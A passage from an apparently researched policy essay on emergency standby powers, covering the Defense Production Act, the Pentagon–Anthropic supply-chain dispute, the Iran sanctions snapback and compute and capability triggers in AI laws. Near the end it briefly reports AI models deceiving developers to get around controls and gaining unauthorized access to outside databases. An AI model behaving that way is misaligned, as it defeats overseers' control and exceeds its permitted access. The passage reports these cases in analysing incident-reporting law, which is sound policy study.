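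A priority order decides who gets a filter first but cannot create more filters. Pfizer, which had not taken federal money to develop its vaccine, had weaker access to some supplies until it negotiated government help in December 2020. The same month, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of its drug for thyroid eye disease because the contractor that bottled it had to make room for vaccines. Vaccines were more urgent, but some patients went without treatment for months.

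GAO also found in November 2020 that the health department had not yet planned how to use the Act against future medical shortages. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which was responsible for much of that work in 2020, said that it may not have had enough trained staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress had given the Pentagon $1 billion for work under the Act, and many members expected the money to go to medical supplies. But the Pentagon set aside about two-thirds for defense suppliers such as shipyards and makers of aircraft parts, arguing that the pandemic had put these companies at risk too.

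On April 28, 2020, President Trump invoked the Act to keep meatpacking plants open after local health officials had closed some because of COVID-19 outbreaks among workers. A House subcommittee later found that the industry's trade group had sent federal officials a draft of such an order. The Agriculture Department never issued a priority order to any plant, but companies could cite Trump's order when local officials wanted to close one.

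### The power Nixon did not want

In August 1970 Congress extended the Defense Production Act and attached a second law, the Economic Stabilization Act, which let the president control prices, rents, wages and salaries. President Richard Nixon had not asked for this power and said he did not intend to use it. Democrats controlled Congress, and some of them expected him to refuse, which would let them blame him for inflation. He signed the bill to keep the Defense Production Act.

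The trigger was very loose. The president could issue whatever orders he thought appropriate to stabilize prices, and inflation did not have to reach a particular rate first.

A year later inflation was above 4%, unemployment was around 6%, foreign governments were exchanging dollars for gold, and Nixon faced an election in 1972. On August 15, 1971, after a weekend meeting with his advisers at Camp David, he announced a 90-day freeze on wages, prices and rents, and he did not need to ask Congress. When a meat workers' union sued, a federal court upheld the law.

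The freeze was popular, and Nixon followed it with a system of boards that approved increases. He relaxed the controls in January 1973, after winning reelection, and imposed a second freeze that June when prices jumped. Some farmers drowned chicks because feed cost more than they could charge for the chickens, and beef ran short. Consumer prices rose 3.4% during 1972, 8.7% during 1973 and 12.3% during 1974.

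Poor harvests and the oil embargo explain part of that rise. Alan Blinder and William Newton (1981) tried to isolate the effect of the controls by leaving out food and energy, and estimated that the controls had lowered other prices by 3 to 4% by February 1974. Most of that reduction disappeared afterward as companies raised prices to catch up. In their model, this catching up accounts for most of the 1974 burst of inflation in those prices, so the controls mainly postponed inflation until after the election.

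Congress let the power to control wages and prices expire on April 30, 1974. The exit rule worked in this case, although a separate law kept controls on oil prices until 1981. The Defense Production Act now forbids wage and price controls unless Congress approves them first, and this ban is one of the few parts of the Act that never expire.

Congress had granted the power partly to embarrass a president it assumed would not use it, because he could then be blamed for every month he did nothing about prices. Legislators drafting a standby power should assume that someone will eventually use it, perhaps for reasons they dislike.

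### Reports on AI training

In October 2023 President Biden used Title VII's information power in an executive order on AI. Companies had to tell the government about plans to train any model using more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

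Opponents argued that a law about wartime supplies was the wrong basis for supervising a new technology in peacetime. But the Commerce Department had long used the same power to survey industries important to defense, and asking a company for information is much milder than telling it what to make. The objection is stronger as a concern about later uses of the law, because if "national defense" covers reports on a chatbot's training, it would seem to cover orders about the chatbot too.

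The arrangement had other weaknesses. The maximum fine for withholding information was $10,000, which is trivial for a company spending hundreds of millions on a model, although the Act also allows up to a year in prison. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. Biden had created the duty by executive order, so Trump could end it without Congress, and he did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The duty ended just as it was becoming important, because the first publicly released models thought to exceed the 10²⁶ threshold appeared within weeks.

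### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US military and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

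*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the main account of what followed. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

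| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using its products; Hegseth orders the label |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the designation under two procurement laws |
| Late March | The California court temporarily blocks one designation |
| April 8 | A federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
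| September 25 | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether it would have worked. Federal rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms, and the Pentagon could have answered that a supplier does not normally tell an army how to use what it buys. The Act's drafters were thinking of steel and aircraft, and their text does little to settle this dispute.

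The laws Hegseth used instead were meant for a different danger. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one earlier use of them that had been publicly reported. The first, section 3252 of the military procurement code, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon computer systems. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The second, a 2018 law covering federal agencies generally, refers more broadly to "any person."

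The Pentagon argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Officials said the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions and had become hostile in the press. They also objected in principle to a supplier having a veto over lawful military action.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it could not access or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that it had offered to help the military switch suppliers. In its view, Hegseth was punishing it for disagreeing in public.

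Judge Rita Lin in California largely agreed with Anthropic, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under section 3252. By August, the government had dropped its claim about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. It relied instead on the danger of a deliberately corrupted update and on its loss of trust in the company. Lin found that the four-page memo justifying the designation was written one business day after Hegseth had announced it, and she found no evidence that he had considered milder measures. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

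She also thought the two threats were inconsistent, since using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger. They are not strictly inconsistent, because an army could depend on a product and worry about its supplier for exactly that reason. But it is difficult to believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage by a company it was still trying to sign a contract with.

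The D.C. Circuit considered the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, having criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

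The difference between the two laws may explain part of the conflict, but it cannot explain all of it, because the courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. The government had stressed the difference before the second ruling, telling the Washington court that the designations were "distinct agency actions," according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

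All sides accept that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, but they disagree over whether it may do so by applying a label that also keeps Anthropic out of other contractors' work. Katsas's worry about restrictions is reasonable for a military buyer, but a model that refuses a task because of openly stated limits is a different problem from one that somebody has sabotaged. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

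The label covers less than Hegseth first announced. He had said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The September ruling leaves the exclusion under the 2018 law in place, whatever happens to the California decision, which Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A request for the full court to rehear the September case was still pending on November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since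 2018.

### What would carry over to AI

A vague condition such as "national defense" makes a power easy to use in an emergency and just as easy to use for other purposes. An official could use an AI law with such a trigger to stop a dangerous model, or to make a developer remove safeguards the official finds inconvenient. Lawmakers should name the dangers that meet the trigger and say what the power may not be used for, as Congress did with wage and price controls. They should also put reporting duties in a statute, so that a new president cannot cancel them in a day. Priority orders could help in an AI emergency, for example by getting computing time for people repairing a widespread security flaw, though other customers would have to wait. The orders would help only if officials had practiced using them.

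## Powers that stayed unused and the Iran sanctions snapback

Accounts of emergency law tend to focus on powers that officials used, which makes standby powers look easier to use than they are. Suppose officials had a standby power in each of ten real emergencies and used it in four. Someone who studied only those four cases might learn that officials acted late or went too far, but not that they left the power unused in most of the emergencies.

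Laws on refugees, pandemics and failing financial firms each gave officials a power written for a crisis, but officials relied on something else. An unused power is not always a failure, since another law may have worked as well. The UN Security Council took the opposite approach with its sanctions on Iran, arranging for them to return unless it voted to stop them.

### Europe's refugee directive

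The European Union adopted the Temporary Protection Directive in 2001, after wars in Bosnia and Kosovo drove large numbers of people into western Europe. It lets displaced people live and work in EU countries without waiting for a decision on an asylum claim.

The trigger is a "mass influx," which the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/55/EC* (2001) defines as the arrival of a large number of displaced people from a specific country or area, without setting a number. The European Commission must first propose using the directive. The Council, where national ministers vote, must then find by a qualified majority that a mass influx exists. A qualified majority generally requires 55% of the member countries, with 65% of the EU's population.

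In 2015 nearly a million people reached Greece, mostly Syrians fleeing civil war, according to the blog EU Immigration and Asylum Law and Policy. The main condition for using the EU's Temporary Protection Directive was met that autumn, according to the Mixed Migration Centre's *The temporary protection of Ukrainian refugees*, but the Commission never proposed using it for these arrivals.

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and more than 650,000 people had entered the EU by March 1. The Commission proposed using the directive the next day, and the Council agreed unanimously on March 4. By October almost 4.4 million people had registered for protection.

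Before 2022, the legal scholar Meltem Ineli-Ciger was confident that six reasons explained why the EU had never used the directive. The first was that "mass influx" was vague, with no objective indicators. She later explained why she had been wrong in an article for ASILE, a research project on asylum. The definition was just as vague in 2022, yet ministers acted within eight days. Vagueness lets officials refuse to act without having to deny any particular fact. Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) conclude that using the directive is essentially a political decision.

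The required majority does not explain the difference very well either. In September 2015 the Council used a different emergency provision to order the relocation of 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, outvoting the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. But Hungary and Poland took in nobody under the relocation plans, and countries moved only about 35,000 of the planned 160,000 people. The Commission therefore had good reason to doubt that another narrow victory would achieve much.

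By 2022, three of the four countries that had voted against relocation stood to gain from a common system because they border Ukraine. Many Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa, which made keeping them out impractical. Westlund and Chernenko, in *Why the Temporary Protection Directive was Activated*, find that governments justified the decision mainly in terms of solidarity, humanitarian concern and political responsibility toward Ukraine. Critics also point to race and religion. A single activation is not enough to separate these explanations, because the refugees were neighbors, mostly white and Christian, and victims of a country that many EU governments feared.

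Once ministers used the directive, they extended its protection for longer than expected. The European Parliament's summary describes a maximum of three years, made up of one year, two automatic six-month extensions and a further year if the Council agrees. But by July 2025 the Council had extended protection for Ukrainians to March 2027, five years after it began.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

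Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can do. An emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare through illness or loss of life, which plainly covers a deadly pandemic. But ministers can use the power only if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate, too slow or too uncertain to rely on. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can then make new ones.

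No government had used Part 2 before COVID-19, and Boris Johnson's government didn't use it during the pandemic either. It introduced a new Coronavirus Bill on March 19, 2020, and Parliament made it law six days later. Ministers imposed the lockdown in England under a public health act from 1984, as the House of Lords Constitution Committee points out. They signed the regulations on March 26, and the House of Commons did not debate them until May 4. Under the 2004 Act, Parliament would have had to approve the regulations within a week.

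The government said using the 2004 Act would have invited a legal challenge. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed the government's business in the Commons, told MPs that ministers had known about the virus too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the Act. Penny Mordaunt, a minister in the Cabinet Office, later told a parliamentary committee that the Act could be used only in particular circumstances, and that measures with such large effects on civil liberties deserved as much scrutiny as possible.

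The UK Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee was unconvinced and thought ministers could have used the 2004 Act as a stopgap while Parliament examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. The law scholars Moosavian, Walker and Blick went further, arguing that ministers made the least use of the emergency law best designed for the purpose, and that their reasons were unacceptable. Civil Service World's *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid* suggested that the government simply disliked the Act's close oversight.

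There is a reasonable case for the new act. The law professor Jeff King told a UK Parliament committee that emergency regulations would have been a poor basis for some of its measures, and that renewing them every month would have been untenable. The Coronavirus Act postponed local elections and gave a legal basis to the furlough scheme, which eventually supported 11 million jobs. But the case for the act does not justify how ministers imposed the lockdown. They did so outside the new act, and with less scrutiny than the 2004 Act would have required.

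The government's legal argument was stronger than its critics allowed. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the 1984 Act authorized the lockdown, and if existing law was adequate, the conditions for using the 2004 Act were hard to meet. The design is at fault because Parliament attached its strictest safeguards to a power that ministers may use only when no other law is adequate, so a looser law can keep the safeguards from ever applying. South Africa's government avoided its constitution's limits in much the same way.

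### Winding up financial firms

Congress created the orderly liquidation authority in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It lets the FDIC, the deposit insurer, take over and wind up a large financial firm whose bankruptcy could endanger the wider economy. Congress wanted to avoid a repeat of 2008, when officials had to choose between a bailout and the disorderly bankruptcy of a firm like Lehman Brothers.

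For most firms, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's must recommend a takeover. The treasury secretary must then consult the president and find, among other things, that the firm is failing and that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability. If the firm objects, the secretary must ask a federal court in Washington for permission. If the court does not rule within 24 hours, the takeover goes ahead.

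No one has used this power. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, regulators used the systemic risk exception, which dates from 1991, to protect all of the banks' depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, but the exception lets it spend more to protect financial stability.

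The newer power, Dodd-Frank's orderly liquidation authority, does not cover insured banks. An opinion article in The Hill argued that Dodd-Frank called for using it in this situation, which is wrong for the banks themselves. Officials could have considered using it for Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, but that would not have protected the bank's depositors, and the parent filed for ordinary bankruptcy a week after the bank failed.

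The number of approvals alone is unlikely to explain the authority's disuse, since the older exception requires nearly as many. According to Mondaq's *A Look at the Fed's Extraordinary Reaction to SVB Collapse*, that exception also needs the approval of two-thirds of both boards and a decision by the treasury secretary after consulting the president. Officials obtained all of these over a weekend in March 2023, so several approvals need not cause much delay when everyone involved already wants to act.

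The exception also has a longer record, with six uses by the Congressional Research Service's (2026) count, five of them in the crisis of 2008–2009. During that crisis, the Service explains elsewhere, officials used a tool meant for failed banks to support two programs open to healthy ones. Congress responded in 2010 by limiting the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over. That limit did not prevent its use in 2023, so the Silicon Valley Bank case is weak evidence that officials are afraid of the newer power. No large financial firm other than a bank has yet provided a real test of whether they are.

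### How the snapback reverses the default

In each of these laws, nothing happens unless officials agree to act. The Iran sanctions snapback turns this around.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it. In 2015 those five and Germany made a deal with Iran that limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. According to an analyst in Just Security, the negotiators worried that a single veto could block new sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

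Resolution 2231, published by the United Nations, avoids this problem by changing the question on which the Council votes:

1. A country that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
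3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Permanent members can use their veto to bring the sanctions back but not to keep them lifted, because the Council votes on a resolution to keep them lifted. The trigger is discretionary, because it depends on one government's judgment, but once it is used the sanctions return automatically unless the Council adopts that resolution or the complaining country says that Iran has resolved the problem.

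The snapback gives a single government a great deal of power, so it matters who qualifies to use it. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to trigger the snapback in 2020. Britain, France and Germany wrote that the attempt was "incapable of legal effect," according to the Crisis Group, and Russia and China also objected. Washington declared the sanctions restored, but most governments ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

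### August and September 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and in 2025 they triggered the snapback themselves. France told the Council that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal and restricted inspections. The three countries also faced a deadline, because Resolution 2231 and the snapback power would both expire on October 18.

| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 28 | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council |
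| September 8 | South Korea, as Council president, introduces a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted |
| September 19 | The resolution fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| September 26 | A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months fails by the same margin |
| September 27 | The 30 days end, and the sanctions return that evening in New York |

The 30 days also gave the parties time to negotiate. The Europeans offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement on inspections on September 9, but the Europeans did not think it went far enough.

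The reversed default probably changed the outcome. The September 19 resolution fell five votes short, so it failed without a veto. If the Council had instead voted on restoring the sanctions, and members had taken the same sides, the proposal would have had the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China could have vetoed it.

### The dispute over validity

Russia, China and Iran do not accept that the sanctions returned. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes Russia's representative: "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Russia and China dispute the Europeans' standing and say the sanctions ended permanently on October 18, 2025. They also blame the crisis on the American withdrawal and accuse the Europeans of breaking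 the deal themselves.

Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notice from a party that believes there has been significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution's wording favors Britain. It does not require the complaining country to have kept all its own promises, and it only "encourages" the parties to try the deal's dispute procedures first. The resolution also cancels the October expiry if the sanctions have already returned. But no court automatically rules on such questions, and governments that reject the notice can act as though the sanctions ended.

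### Sanctions without monitors

The snapback was supposed to bring back a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to investigate violations. But the committee works by consensus, so Russia and China could block it without a veto. In April 2026, according to Security Council Report, they apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the panel. The Council also could not agree on a chair for the committee.

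The panel also had a fixed term, unlike the sanctions and the committee. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed its renewal, although 11 members voted in favor. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council had never managed to appoint the panel's members. Resolution 2231 protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the panel that would help enforce them.

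Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every country, as *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports. The United States is seeking a new multilateral body to monitor them, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Eleven countries set a precedent in 2024 when they formed their own monitoring team after Russia vetoed renewing the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China are unlikely to cooperate with it.

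The snapback had some effect, since the EU restored its own sanctions within two days, but it has not solved the nuclear problem. A year later, Britain's UN ambassador said that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and that inspectors could not verify where it was. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the snapback, and went to war with Iran again in February 2026, so it is hard to isolate what the sanctions achieved. The sanctions will also be difficult to remove, because lifting them again requires a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

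### What would carry over to AI

An AI law that requires several agencies to approve an emergency order should say what happens if one of them does not answer. The 24-hour limit in the orderly liquidation authority is a useful model, because a slow court cannot block a takeover by doing nothing. A reversed default could also help when a regulator relaxes a safeguard on a trial basis. The safeguard would return after a credible complaint unless a board voted to keep it relaxed. The law would need to say who may complain, and give inspectors funding and appointments that opponents of the safeguard could not block. A reversed default makes failures to act rarer but false alarms more likely, so it suits a temporary restriction better than an order to delete a model. Unlike the Security Council, a national regulator would usually have courts to settle whether a complaint was valid.

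## Capability and compute triggers in today's AI rules

The main laws on advanced AI start with the number of arithmetic operations a company used to train a model. That is easier to establish than the trigger for the Iran snapback, which required one government to accuse another of breaking its promises. The European Union and three American states have passed laws with a compute threshold, and all four laws also require companies to report serious incidents. Triggers based on what a model can do appear mainly in policies that AI companies write for themselves and can change. Companies also paused some of their work in 2026, but these pauses followed an incident or an executive's judgment more than any promise made in advance.

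### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities." *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is used here as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure.

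*Article 52* requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Companies usually know early because they have to reserve computing equipment for a large training run, according to an explanatory note to the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Compute is therefore one of the few indicators that can give a warning before the model exists.

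The company can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. A company that objects to the designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then offer new reasons. The Act thus combines an automatic trigger with a discretionary one, which makes sense because the threshold is such a rough indicator of risk.

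Companies with models in this group must assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand information and test models itself. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with sales of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion.

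The strongest power is in *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Oddly, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern," but a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate." The article sets no end date for a restriction.

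Companies are unlikely to face a recall soon. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and keep its formal powers in reserve. That may be the quickest way to fix an honest mistake, but American bank supervisors also had long discussions with banks that later failed. The AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

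### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the federal reporting order that President Trump revoked. Their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
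|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 2028 |

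*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires every developer above the compute threshold to publish a short report with each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its tests for catastrophic risks, and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of models it uses internally.

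New York's governor signed the final version of its law on March 27, 2026. The law shares some key definitions with California's but differs in other ways, including the shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also register with the state by January 1, 2027, and on November 17 the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Illinois adds a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In all three states, the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, a small sum for companies of this size.

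The triggers in these laws are mainly a developer's size or an incident. The laws mention dangerous capabilities but let companies set the thresholds. A large developer in California must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do in that case. The law does not specify which capabilities the developer must choose or require it to stop at any particular result. The developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

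The revenue threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a model's danger does not depend on its owner's sales. California's legislators acknowledged in the law itself that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

The incident trigger has a more serious weakness, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical incident until it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a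 Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, notes that AI models have gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A developer would probably not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the developer. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by requiring plants to use readings from inside the plant.

New York and Illinois use the same four categories but start the reporting period sooner. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours can begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar provision. A company therefore cannot easily delay its report by prolonging its investigation, just as a nuclear plant's operator cannot use its 15 minutes to fix the fault.

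Singer and colleagues defend the California law as a way to gather evidence when acting too early might lock in bad policies and waiting might leave people exposed. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, and reports on internal use should help. But gathering evidence is different from having a power ready for an emergency, and powers to order a model shut down are still mostly proposals.

### How a compute threshold ages

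*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, because it is an objective measure that developers can estimate in advance. But the article also lists two opposing trends that make a fixed threshold less useful over time.

Companies keep training larger models. The compute used to train notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, the largest training runs grow from Europe's compute threshold to the American one in about a year and a half. A threshold that at first covers a few exceptional models eventually covers many unremarkable ones, which leads to false alarms.

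Better algorithms cause misses. The article cites estimates that they are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If this continued, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need only a sixteenth as much in three years:

10²⁶ / 2^(36/9) = 10²⁶ / 16 ≈ 6 × 10²⁴.

A developer could then produce the same capability without reaching even the European threshold. The old Dow thresholds only became too easy to reach, so the exchanges could fix the problem by raising them. Raising a compute threshold would exempt unremarkable models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient, capable ones. No single compute threshold can exclude the first group and still cover the second, which is a good argument for letting officials designate models below the threshold, as the EU does.

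The laws provide for updates. The Commission must amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. A similar plan did not keep the Dow thresholds up to date.

Developers and regulators also have to agree on what counts as training. Published estimates often include only the final run of pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of data. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. These differences can determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

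### Anthropic's capability thresholds

A capability trigger should track danger more closely than a compute trigger. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using compute to find models that need scrutiny and capability to decide whether a company must add safeguards. In theory they would prefer to measure risk directly, as aviation regulators do. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, so for now they would use these estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds.

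Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are the clearest example of a company carrying out such a plan. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these protections include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights. Nobody can say whether this was a false alarm without knowing how much help the model would have given.

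GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy then included a stricter promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, on February 24, 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

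The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds a public list of safety goals, some outside review, and reports on the overall risk of the company's models. Anthropic also promises to follow stricter recommendations if it is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. A later version makes clear that the company may still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

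The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless. The person who led the policy's rewrite answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, but conceded that people could easily have understood the policy as a promise to pause even if competitors did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

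Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested. California's SB 53 would not have prevented the withdrawal, because it requires a developer to follow its current framework but lets the developer replace that framework. Anthropic also handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents.

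### The biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It meets the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. There are perhaps a few hundred such experts worldwide.

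Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden leap.

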